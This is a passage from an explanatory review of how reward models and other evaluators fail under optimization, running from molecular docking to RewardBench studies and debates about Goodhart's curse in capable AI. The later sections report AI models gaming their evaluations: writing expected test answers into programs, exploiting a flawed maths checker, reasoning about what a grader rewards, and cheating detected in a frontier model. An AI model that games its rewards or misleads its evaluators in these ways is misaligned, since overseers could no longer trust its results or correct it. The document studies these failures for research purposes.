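Chemists can score the top molecules again with a different formula and discard those on which the two formulas disagree, instead of moving down the list. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this with FACTS, a method that estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the docking program. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) gives most of the figures.

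The researchers first rescored more than 1,400 molecules that chemists had already tested in the 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC screen. When they plotted the two scores against each other, most of the active molecules formed one cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside it, 262 were inactive. These probable artefacts accounted for at most about a quarter of the inactive molecules in the screen, so most of its failures were ordinary errors. On nine other targets, FACTS flagged between 7 and 19 percent of the top docking hits. The flagged molecules included no strong binders for six of these targets and one for each of the other three.

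They then chose 128 untested, very high-scoring AmpC molecules, 39 of which FACTS had flagged. None of the 39 was active, but 51 of the other 89 were. The hit rate was therefore 57 percent among the unflagged molecules, compared with 40 percent for all 128. FACTS flagged about half of the inactive molecules, and the other 38 passed the filter.

Two slower methods gave mixed results on these molecules. GBMV caught at most 24 of the artefacts and wrongly flagged nine real binders, while free energy perturbation, a detailed simulation of binding, caught 37 and wrongly flagged none. The comparison favours FACTS, because the researchers had used it to decide which molecules were suspicious. But GBMV's failures show that a slower second method isn't necessarily a better filter.

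A second method can only catch mistakes that it doesn't share with the first. Suppose each of two formulas greatly overrates one molecule in 100,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overrate the same molecule only once in 10 billion, so a library of a billion probably contains no such molecule. If the second formula repeats even a tenth of the first one's mistakes, both overrate the same 1,000 molecules, more than enough to fill a list of 100. Shared errors limit an ensemble of reward models in the same way. If both formulas start from the same incorrect structure, such as one with a misplaced hydrogen atom, they could easily make the same mistake.

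Even with an independent second formula, more bad molecules get through as the library grows. In a library of a trillion, about 100 bad molecules would score well on both formulas by chance. If chemists use the second score only to reject molecules, its rare mistakes should be no more common on the shortlist than elsewhere, provided they are unrelated to the first formula's. But if chemists sort the shortlist by the second score and keep the top, they begin to select for the second formula's mistakes too.

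In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer machine-learning methods could separate binders from non-binders in three docking hit lists. Boltz-2 predicts binding strength directly. For AlphaFold3, they used its confidence in the molecule's predicted position. The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would give 50 percent.

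| Protein | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 | 506 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| D4 | 541 | 71% | 71% | 46% |

Overall, the new methods did no better than docking, which is about 10,000 times as fast. Kim and colleagues think the comparison favours docking because docking had chosen most of the molecules. That selection could also put docking at a disadvantage, since many of the non-binders were on the lists because docking had scored them too highly.

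The scores from docking and the new methods were only weakly correlated, and Kim and colleagues suggest that combining them may help. But the second score must also distinguish binders from non-binders. AlphaFold3's confidence was slightly worse than guessing on the D4 list, so filtering by it there would have discarded binders about as often as non-binders. Boltz-2 is a better candidate for a second evaluator because it ranked molecules about as well as docking on two of the lists and better than chance on all three.

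Different programs can also share mistakes. In a separate test on a coronavirus protein, Kim and colleagues compared the predicted positions of molecules with X-ray structures. The sizes of AlphaFold3's errors correlated at 0.72 with those of Chai-1, a similar machine-learning program, but at only 0.45 with those of docking. A chemist who already used AlphaFold3 would therefore probably learn more from a docking program than from Chai-1, even though docking placed only 40 percent of the molecules correctly, compared with about 70 percent for Chai-1.

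## What a claim of 95 percent accuracy leaves out

An evaluator is "95 percent accurate" if it agreed with the labels on 95 percent of a set of examples. With other labels or other examples, its figure could be very different. Most published figures for reward models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers that people or other models have already judged. Several research groups have compared these figures with what happens when an optimizer uses the same reward models.

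### Similar accuracy, different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same version of Llama 3, each with a different share of its training labels reversed at random. They treated each model in turn as the true value and the other nine as evaluators, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured the evaluator's accuracy on pairs of answers from the widely used benchmark RewardBench. They also optimized a language model against the evaluator, using best-of-N and PPO, then divided the gain in true value by the gain from optimizing the true value directly.

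The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates it. Still, evaluators with nearly the same accuracy led to quite different policies.

If each score were the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, accuracy alone would determine the result. Wen and colleagues express this relationship as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. For an evaluator that ranks a share a of random pairs correctly,

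share of a high score that is real = cos²(π × a),

where the share is the expected true value divided by the score, both measured from their averages. Its square root is the correlation between score and true value, which is also the fraction of the attainable gain that best-of-N achieves.

| Random pairs ranked correctly | Share of a high score that is real | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
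| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

With such errors, 95 percent accuracy on pairs is almost as good as perfect accuracy, however hard the optimizer searches. But some of the 90 combinations did not fit this curve. The true value of the selected answers hardly fell as N grew when one reward model defined it, but it fell noticeably for nearly every evaluator when another did, even though the accuracies were similar.

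Errors at the very top of the ranking do far more damage in best-of-N selection than errors elsewhere. An evaluator that gives its top scores to the worst 2.6 percent of answers and makes no other mistakes still ranks 95 percent of random pairs correctly, but best-of-100 returns one of those worst answers 93 percent of the time.

### Accuracy on which outputs

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models to guide the small language model Pythia-2.8B. The reward models differed in the share of their training prompts that came with Pythia's own answers. The other prompts came with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons. A larger reward model supplied all the labels, and the study treated its scores as the true values.

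| Training prompts with Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the answers it would score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination were poor at training other models and tended to cause reward hacking.

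Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on answers by the language model they were going to optimize. The results probably differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues randomly reversed some training labels, which makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, so almost any test will show the damage. Razin and colleagues' reward models were good at different kinds of answers, so the choice of test mattered a great deal.

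How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from people using chatbots. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 public reward models and compared the gains in true value with each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts and on the training prompts. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the gains much less well. Its correlation with the gains was negative, so a developer who chose the reward model with the better benchmark score would often have gotten smaller gains.

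### Verdicts, pairs and longer lists

When an evaluator judges answers one at a time, its accuracy depends on how many of the test answers are good. If 95 percent are good, an evaluator that accepts every answer is 95 percent accurate, but selecting with it is no better than choosing at random. An evaluator that rejects every answer is just as accurate if only 5 percent are good.

Tests on pairs avoid this problem when each pair contains one better and one worse answer. But an evaluator can rank a pair correctly even when both answers are too poor to use. Accuracy on pairs is also weak evidence that an evaluator can pick the right answer from many. Suppose each question has one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and five of the wrong ones outscore the right one. The evaluator then ranks the right answer above a wrong one in about 95 percent of pairs, but the answer it scores highest is always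 wrong.

RewardBench 2 partly tests selection. Most of its questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of the usual 50. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also made the questions harder, but some of the drop may come from the format. A model that ranks 90 percent of right-and-wrong pairs correctly could pick the right answer out of four 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same questions.

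### Easy comparisons

The average also depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 84.1 percent overall. It scored 98.4 percent when the wrong answers were off-topic, but only 66.3 percent when it had to judge whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

Wen and colleagues found that which comparisons are most informative depends on the optimizer. For best-of-N, accuracy best predicted results when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, comparing top answers with middling ones worked better, probably because PPO moves the policy further and its later answers are mostly good. A test made up of obvious failures is therefore the least useful for measuring how well an evaluator judges the answers that a strong optimizer has to choose between.

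*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a robot experiment that easily detected failures can hide an important weakness in an evaluator. The evaluator, Robometer, is a reward model that estimates the probability of success from an instruction and camera images of a robot's attempt. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. In most of its other failures, it made little progress.

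Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 percent, barely better than guessing. These attempts made up 17 percent of the failures, and on the remaining 83 percent Robometer was right about 91 percent of the time, which gives the overall figure:

0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, the overall figure would still have been 76 percent.

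Luo and colleagues then trained the robot's policy in simulation, either on Robometer's scores or on the simulator's exact record of whether the task was complete.

| Outcome | Average Robometer score before training | Share before training | Share after training on Robometer | Share after training on the exact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
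| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer raised the rate of wrong-drawer attempts by about as much as it raised the success rate. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy and the success rate would have seen nothing wrong. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 percent before training, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the exact record.

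The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty explains this result. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which was 0.32 here. Robometer gave both successes and wrong-drawer attempts about twice that score on average, so both replaced the low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer attempts didn't have to score higher than successes to become more common.

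Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer collects attempts by the untrained policy, sorts them by outcome and compares the average score of each outcome. If a bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a particular cube. The check predicted that stacking the wrong cube would become more common in only one of three layouts, and in that layout its share of attempts rose from 20 to 69 percent. The check needed at most 512 attempts, while a single training run used 5,040.

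The check catches only failures that someone has thought to label and that the untrained policy already produces. Opening the wrong drawer was an obvious category to label, and it happened in one attempt out of seven. The check would have missed the "{" that a maths checker wrongly accepted.

### Against whose labels

If an evaluator agrees with the labels on 95 percent of examples and the labels themselves are 95 percent correct, its real accuracy could be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. An evaluator that has learned its labellers' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

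For many questions, people also disagree without anyone being mistaken. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other was designed to avoid them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for the answers that met the criteria and 4.3 to 4.7 for the others. On the user's criteria, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5.

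The best reward model that Ma and colleagues tested reached 75.94 percent accuracy in its best subject area. The main tests gave the models no information about the user, so this score does not mean it was a bad evaluator. An evaluator can be good at predicting what people generally like and still often be wrong about what one person wants. Accuracy fell when they added the user's past questions to the input, but it recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

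Ma and colleagues also say that scores on their benchmark strongly predict the results of optimization. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two earlier personalized benchmarks. But with only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes have different effects on training. False positives on answers that an optimizer can find are the most dangerous, as the accepted-answer formula for checkers showed. Shang and colleagues prove that other errors do almost no harm and that some speed up learning.

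Their simplest model gives each answer a number, its logit, which determines its probability. Training changes the logit at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 percent, and the remaining answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.4, eight times as fast. The best answer therefore becomes less likely at first, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre one for a long time.

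Now suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and the mediocre answer's logit falls at a rate of 0.05. The policy then moves directly towards the best answer. The error helps training, even though it would lower the evaluator's score in an accuracy test.

A wrong score does little harm if it is still below the policy's average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. The exception is an answer that is actually one of the best. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes also have little effect, since those answers contribute little to each update. This second result applies to a fixed amount of training, and for longer training the misjudged answers must be exponentially rarer. Long training, or best-of-N with a large N, could therefore still find a rare error.

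Shang and colleagues used these ideas to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gain in true value stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

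In a related experiment on partial credit, Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints, one of which it already satisfied much more often than the other. When each constraint earned half the reward, the model could end up learning only the easier one. When only fully correct answers earned a reward, it learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Whether it is better to give partial credit therefore depends on how often the model already gets everything right.

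### Distances between scores

Accuracy on pairs depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. If an evaluator gives nearly the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to

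(variance of the scores)^(−1/3).

Making the variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this limit 10 times larger.

To test this, they took the reward model that served as the true value and compressed the gaps between its scores without changing their order. The compressed scores were perfectly accurate by definition, but their variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect reward models. Pythia improved much more slowly when trained on these scores than on less accurate ones. In the first few passes over the training prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than even the uncompressed true value.

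The imperfect reward models lost their advantage with longer training, as true value levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. High variance wasn't enough on its own. In a comparison of four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its scores the most, but true value did not rise by as much because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, partly because variance depends on which answers a language model tends to write.

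The variance of the scores matters for learning by small steps but not for best-of-N, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### After how much search

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts the results of both kinds of optimization. For best-of-N, they generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

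This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate strong reward models from weak ones when selection is mild. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can separate two strong models, because the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. It also provides little evidence about stronger selection, because errors that occur once in 10,000 answers hardly affect best-of-16 but could ruin a search through 10,000 answers.

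The results for PPO were quite different. Malik and colleagues trained the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy had, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

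The difference in starting point could be small. Tulu and the Llama Instruct model behind some of the unsuccessful reward models come from the same pretrained version of Llama. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model. This dependence on the policy may also explain some of the negative correlations that Shang and colleagues found, since their 13 reward models came from several families.

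Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the PPO runs for each reward model. Their comparison therefore shows how good a policy can get if the developer knows when to stop, but not how much it deteriorates if training continues.

### What a worst-case claim would need

A developer could try to make the average error so small that it stays small after search. Best-of-N raises the error on returned answers to at most N times the average error. Guaranteeing that the error on returned answers stays below 1 percent at N = 1,000 therefore requires an average error below 1 in 100,000.

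Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of data. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about exp(−nε). This falls to 5 percent when nε is about 3. So if n tests show no errors, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Answers drawn per prompt | Average error that guarantees at most 1% on returned answers | Tests needed, with no errors |
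|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A single error among the 300,000 tests would raise the number required to about 474,000. The labels would also have to be nearly free of errors. If human judges are wrong about one answer in 1,000, even a perfect evaluator would appear to fail about 300 tests. An evaluator that is "95 percent accurate" has an average error rate 5,000 times too high for this guarantee.

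This condition is sufficient no matter where in the ranking the errors fall, but it is often far stricter than necessary. If errors are unrelated to scores, an average error of 1 percent would be enough.

With N = 1,000, 99 percent of the returned answers come from the top 0.46 percent of the base distribution. An evaluator could give the wrong verdict on every answer below that level, for an average error of more than 99 percent, and still be wrong about only 1 percent of the returned answers.

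A developer who wants to know the error rate on returned answers can measure it directly. By the same rule of three, 300 returned answers without an error are enough to show that the rate is below 1 percent. At N = 1,000, producing them requires generating and scoring 300,000 answers, which a computer can do automatically. Judging the true value of an answer is slow and expensive, and the direct test needs 1,000 times fewer judgments than the worst-case limit does. However, its result applies only to this language model, this kind of prompt and this amount of search. The worst-case limit covers every way of selecting answers that makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely as it was without selection.

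### What a useful report would contain

The most useful figure is the error on selected outputs at several levels of search. For best-of-N, a developer could measure it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 answers to each of 300 prompts that played no part in training the evaluator, and score them all.
2. For N = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, take the highest-scoring of the first N answers to each prompt.
3. Give these answers to judges who do not see the scores.
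4. Plot the evaluator's error rate against N, together with the share of answers that are actually good.

This requires at most 1,800 judgments, and fewer when the same answer wins at several values of N. An error rate near 5 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise from 5 to 40 percent but not to compare two similar evaluators. The same plot should also show the share of good answers, because the error rate on selected answers does not by itself measure quality.

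The judges should be independent of the evaluator so that they don't share its mistakes. The report should describe how the judges reached their verdicts, how often they disagreed and what kinds of errors they found. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reporting wrong-drawer attempts separately would have shown the problem that the success rate hid.

For training, the horizontal axis would be the number of training steps or the KL divergence from the base model, and the judges would assess new answers from the policy at each checkpoint. The curve should continue past the checkpoint the developer plans to release, to show whether true value is still rising there or has started to fall. If the developer later changes the language model, retrains the evaluator or searches harder than at the last point on the curve, they need to measure new points.

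## How far the argument reaches for highly capable AI

A developer can measure an evaluator's error on selected outputs only for existing systems and amounts of search. Concern about more capable AI therefore has to rest on general principles. Some writers argue that a highly capable system would turn even small flaws in an evaluator into disasters. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that real systems will meet its assumptions.

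### Small probabilities under strong search

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant argues that any strong optimization, not only the adversarial kind, can make very small probabilities large. His first example uses independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number has about a 0.003 percent chance of exceeding 4, but the highest number in a large enough set almost certainly does. Garrabrant gives the chance as about 0.006 percent, which also counts numbers below minus 4.

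In his second example, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the optimizer picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is about equally likely to come from either end. With very many numbers, it is almost always close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the optimizer measures from 0.501 instead, the pick is almost always close to 0.

| Numbers drawn | Chance that the highest normal draw exceeds 4 | Chance that the draw furthest from 0.499 is at the upper end |
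|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 27% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 million | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Garrabrant concludes that under strong optimization, even people who only want an approximately correct result need a mathematician's precision. He asks for the kind of understanding of AI systems that engineers have of steam engines, not for certainty that a system is safe.

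The second example shows that a tiny error can reverse which output an optimizer returns, but the new output may be almost as good. Suppose someone wants the number between 0 and 1 that is furthest from 0.501, but their evaluator measures distance from 0.499. The optimizer then returns a number near 1 instead of one near 0. Since 1 is 0.499 away from 0.501 and 0 is 0.501 away, the mistake reduces the distance by only 0.002. More generally, if an evaluator's error is never larger than δ on any output, the true value of the highest-scoring output is within 2δ of the best available, however hard the optimizer searches. Strong search therefore does serious harm only if it can reach an output that the evaluator misjudges badly.

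### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky argues that a search over a rich enough space will reach outputs that the evaluator overrates. He calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". If people give a powerful AI system an imperfect measure of their values, the system will tend to find outcomes that the measure overrates. Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as systems become more capable, because they will search a larger space and find smaller flaws in the measure.

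A system that can plan also makes it harder to correct an evaluator by retraining it on new outputs. People can usually correct a score only after seeing the output that received it. A capable planner could predict that an unfamiliar plan would score very highly without having tried anything like it, and if that plan is catastrophic, correcting its score afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

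Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. He says it does little harm in the jointly normal case. Kwa and colleagues have since proved conditions for independent errors, but errors in a measure of human values probably depend on what is being measured.

The evidence on whether more capable systems find more flaws is mixed. In the gold-model experiment, the larger policy exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. In the experiment with access rules, better preparatory training made a solver more likely to exploit a flawed checker. Both experiments used models far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

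For the curse to cause a disaster, four things have to be true:

- The search is strong enough to find rare errors.
- The space it can reach contains bad outputs that the evaluator greatly overrates.
- The errors have a heavy enough tail, or depend on true value in such a way, that these outputs outscore the best good ones.
- The system, or the process that selects its outputs, optimizes against the evaluator.

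### Keeping stronger systems in check

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Garrabrant's argument applies to a system vastly more intelligent than humans. But he pointed out that people often optimize against one another and still keep each other in check, without a deep understanding of how human minds work. He suggested that as AI systems gradually improve, people might keep them in check in the same way, though he described himself as confused about the question overall.

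A critic replied that making software secure against human attackers already requires the precision Garrabrant describes, and that the main difference is how much harm a failure does. Shah agreed. Human society is therefore evidence that people can live with many exploitable flaws when each failure does limited harm, but not that the flaws are hard to find.

Shah explained his position further in a 2019 discussion of *Useful does not mean secure*, a post on whether AI safety needs the methods of computer security. He thinks developers should avoid building powerful adversarial optimizers by making systems that try to do what people want. If that fails, they could limit the systems' power or not build them. Developers would still need very low failure rates, because a random failure could create an adversarial optimizer that is hard to correct.

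He also doubts that successful AI systems will pursue a simple, explicit goal, because such a system would keep breaking common-sense rules long before it reached human-level intelligence. A system uncertain about its goal would have a reason to avoid extreme outcomes, because those are good for only a few of the goals it considers possible. He is therefore disputing the assumption that the system optimizes against one fixed evaluator.

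Yudkowsky argues that a system's uncertainty about its goal may not last. Suppose developers define human values in terms of the human brain, but the definition is slightly wrong. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence of what the definition implies. Later it studies the brain in detail and becomes certain that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, so their objections no longer change its estimate. The uncertainty protects people only if it remains high wherever the definition is wrong.

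The critics in the 2019 discussion agree with Shah that nobody should build an AI system that has to be outwitted, but they disagree with him about how easily developers can avoid building one. Nate Soares of MIRI compares the problem to a program with a dozen vulnerabilities that are minor in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker can find all twelve and combine them into an attack the programmer never imagined. In his view, an AI system that searches a very large space for good solutions can reach similar combinations, even without an attacker.

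Shah hopes smaller failures will reveal these routes before a failure becomes catastrophic. His hope depends on AI capabilities improving continuously, and he says he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. Yudkowsky's concern doesn't require a sudden jump, because he thinks even a year of rapid improvement would leave too little time to respond. METR found easily visible cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some support for Shah.

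*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further than Shah and claims that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence. It also ranks detecting failures above preventing them. The essay deliberately states its claims as strongly as possible, without caveats. If they are right, an optimizer may still select outputs that the evaluator misjudges, but each error is less likely to be fatal.

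### Do trained networks search for high scores?

Another objection is that training a network to get a high score doesn't give it the goal of getting one. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes this point about prediction in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. A network trained to predict need not try to make the world easier to predict. For example, developers trained GPT-3 extensively to predict text, but if someone asked it to choose its own training data, it would not by default pick the most predictable text.

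A comment in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* disputes the claim that optimization drives neglected variables to extremes, on the grounds that most of a network's parameters stay moderate during training. This is weak evidence about the network's behaviour, because moderate parameters can still produce extreme outputs. In the two-sphere experiment, small errors in a network's coefficients were enough for a search to find misclassified points.

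Whether a system searches for flaws depends partly on its design. Another contributor to the same discussion gives the example of agents that, like KataGo, search through possible actions and score the results with a value network. Such an agent's planner looks for inputs that the value network overrates. A network that only imitates text has no planner, but best-of-N can make it part of an optimizer.

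A planner can still use a flawed evaluator for a long time without encountering its worst errors. KataGo apparently played ordinary games for years without exposing its errors about loops of stones, although Go is a much narrower setting than the real world.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing their task to completing it without reward. An agent trained to find pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which don't train a separate model of the environment. Critics reply that even these methods could produce a network that has learned to plan internally.

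Turner returned to the question in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models often exploit flawed tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner regards this as finding an unintended solution to the task, not as choosing actions because they bring reward. He notes that there were no experimental data on whether models choose actions for that reason without tampering with the reward itself.

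Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes a way to get such data. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is to do the task behaves identically to one whose goal is to please the grader. The researchers therefore trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new belief even though the intended task has not changed, that is evidence that it aims for the grader's approval.

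OpenAI reported in July 2026 that several frontier models, without special prompting, had explicitly reasoned during training about what the grader would reward. OpenAI considers this reasoning evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating that belief. A model might also seek approval only to serve some other goal, such as avoiding modification.

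The interpretation remains in dispute. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant cites the belief-changing experiment as evidence that the models are adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Another responds that any capable language model will consider where its input came from, so thinking about a grader could be a reasonable inference about the situation and not a sign of what the model is trying to achieve.

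Evaluator errors can cause harm even if no model seeks reward. The solver that learned to answer maths problems with "{" didn't need to know that a checker existed. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), who measured how often frontier models exploit flawed tasks, warns that rewards with such loopholes can reinforce misaligned behaviour and make it spread to other situations.

The model's motive affects which evaluator errors the search can find. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy has tried it, but a model that deliberately seeks a high score could work out an exploit that never appeared in training.

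### Avoiding designs that maximize an evaluator's output

In a 2022 essay, Turner proposes that we stop building agents whose goal is a high evaluation. He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. A child who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work gains by fooling her, but a child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for ways to fool her.

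A system whose goal is to have its plans rated as producing diamonds has a reason to find plans that mislead the evaluator, while a system whose goal is to produce diamonds does not. Turner is about 95 percent confident that developers won't manage to train an evaluator that is secure against a system of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the system.

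*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that an agent's values guide its search and are not what it tries to maximize, so they don't have to withstand every misleading input. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also try to avoid such inputs, because they would interfere with what it wants. Pope similarly argues that a sensible person would not trust the conclusions of a book that a genie wrote to be as convincing as possible.

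Turner's argument concerns the finished agent's motives, and he explicitly allows developers to use evaluators during training. Such an evaluator has to score whatever the policy produces, including outputs that exploit its errors. The argument therefore does not rule out the errors that training selects.

Shah's main objection is that developers have to give an agent its values and may reward the wrong thing when they do. If an agent shows its camera a picture of diamonds and the developers mistake it for real diamonds, they may train the agent to value pictures of diamonds. The mother could likewise end up with a child who values difficult courses, takes harder and harder ones, and gets worse and worse grades.

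Even an agent with nearly the right goal could run into cases at the edge of its own concepts. Shah imagines an AI system with fleets of diamond factories that finds a slightly more efficient process, which leaves some impurities in the stones. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot at that scale, so the system has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency then tests the definition of a diamond, even though the system isn't trying to fool anyone.

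The longer discussion of adversarial robustness depends on the same question. One side expects an agent that learned to value diamonds to study geology, because that kind of thinking produced diamonds in training, while looking for loopholes in its idea of a diamond never gained it anything. The other side expects that a new environment will contain easily made imitations that the agent mistakenly values as diamonds, and that an ordinary search for diamonds will find them. Turner concedes that an agent can make such mistakes. The child who values hard work might ask a friend to perform brain surgery on him to reduce distractions, because he overestimates its chance of working.

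Turner's distinction identifies a real difference in incentive, but a system also needs the ability to exploit an evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates incentive and ability separately for several ways of using one AI system to help train another. It rates the incentive to exploit the helper as low for supervised imitation and the ability as medium. For auditing tools, it rates the incentive as medium and the ability as low. These ratings are subjective, and the paper finds at least some risk in every approach.

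### Searching less hard

Mild optimization means looking for a good result without trying to find the best possible one. It takes the evaluator's flaws as given and limits the strength of the search. For example, people help a friend with an essay without spending every waking hour on it.

Critics answer that mild optimization weakens Goodhart's curse but doesn't remove it, unless something caps the harm no matter how strong the search gets. Yudkowsky adds that a flawed definition of "mild" might contain a loophole that allows a lot of optimization. Quantilizers partly meet this objection, because their limit on the density ratio holds however many candidates they consider.

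That limit is useful only if the base distribution produces excellent outputs much more often than disastrous ones. If the two are equally common, a quantilizer selective enough to pick out the excellent outputs has no safety guarantee, because every output it chooses from could be disastrous.

More capable AI could make this trade-off easier or harder. If better training makes excellent plans common and disastrous ones rarer, a developer can get good results with little selection. But if people use AI to find plans that the base model almost never produces, they have to allow very large density ratios, which make the guarantee correspondingly weak.
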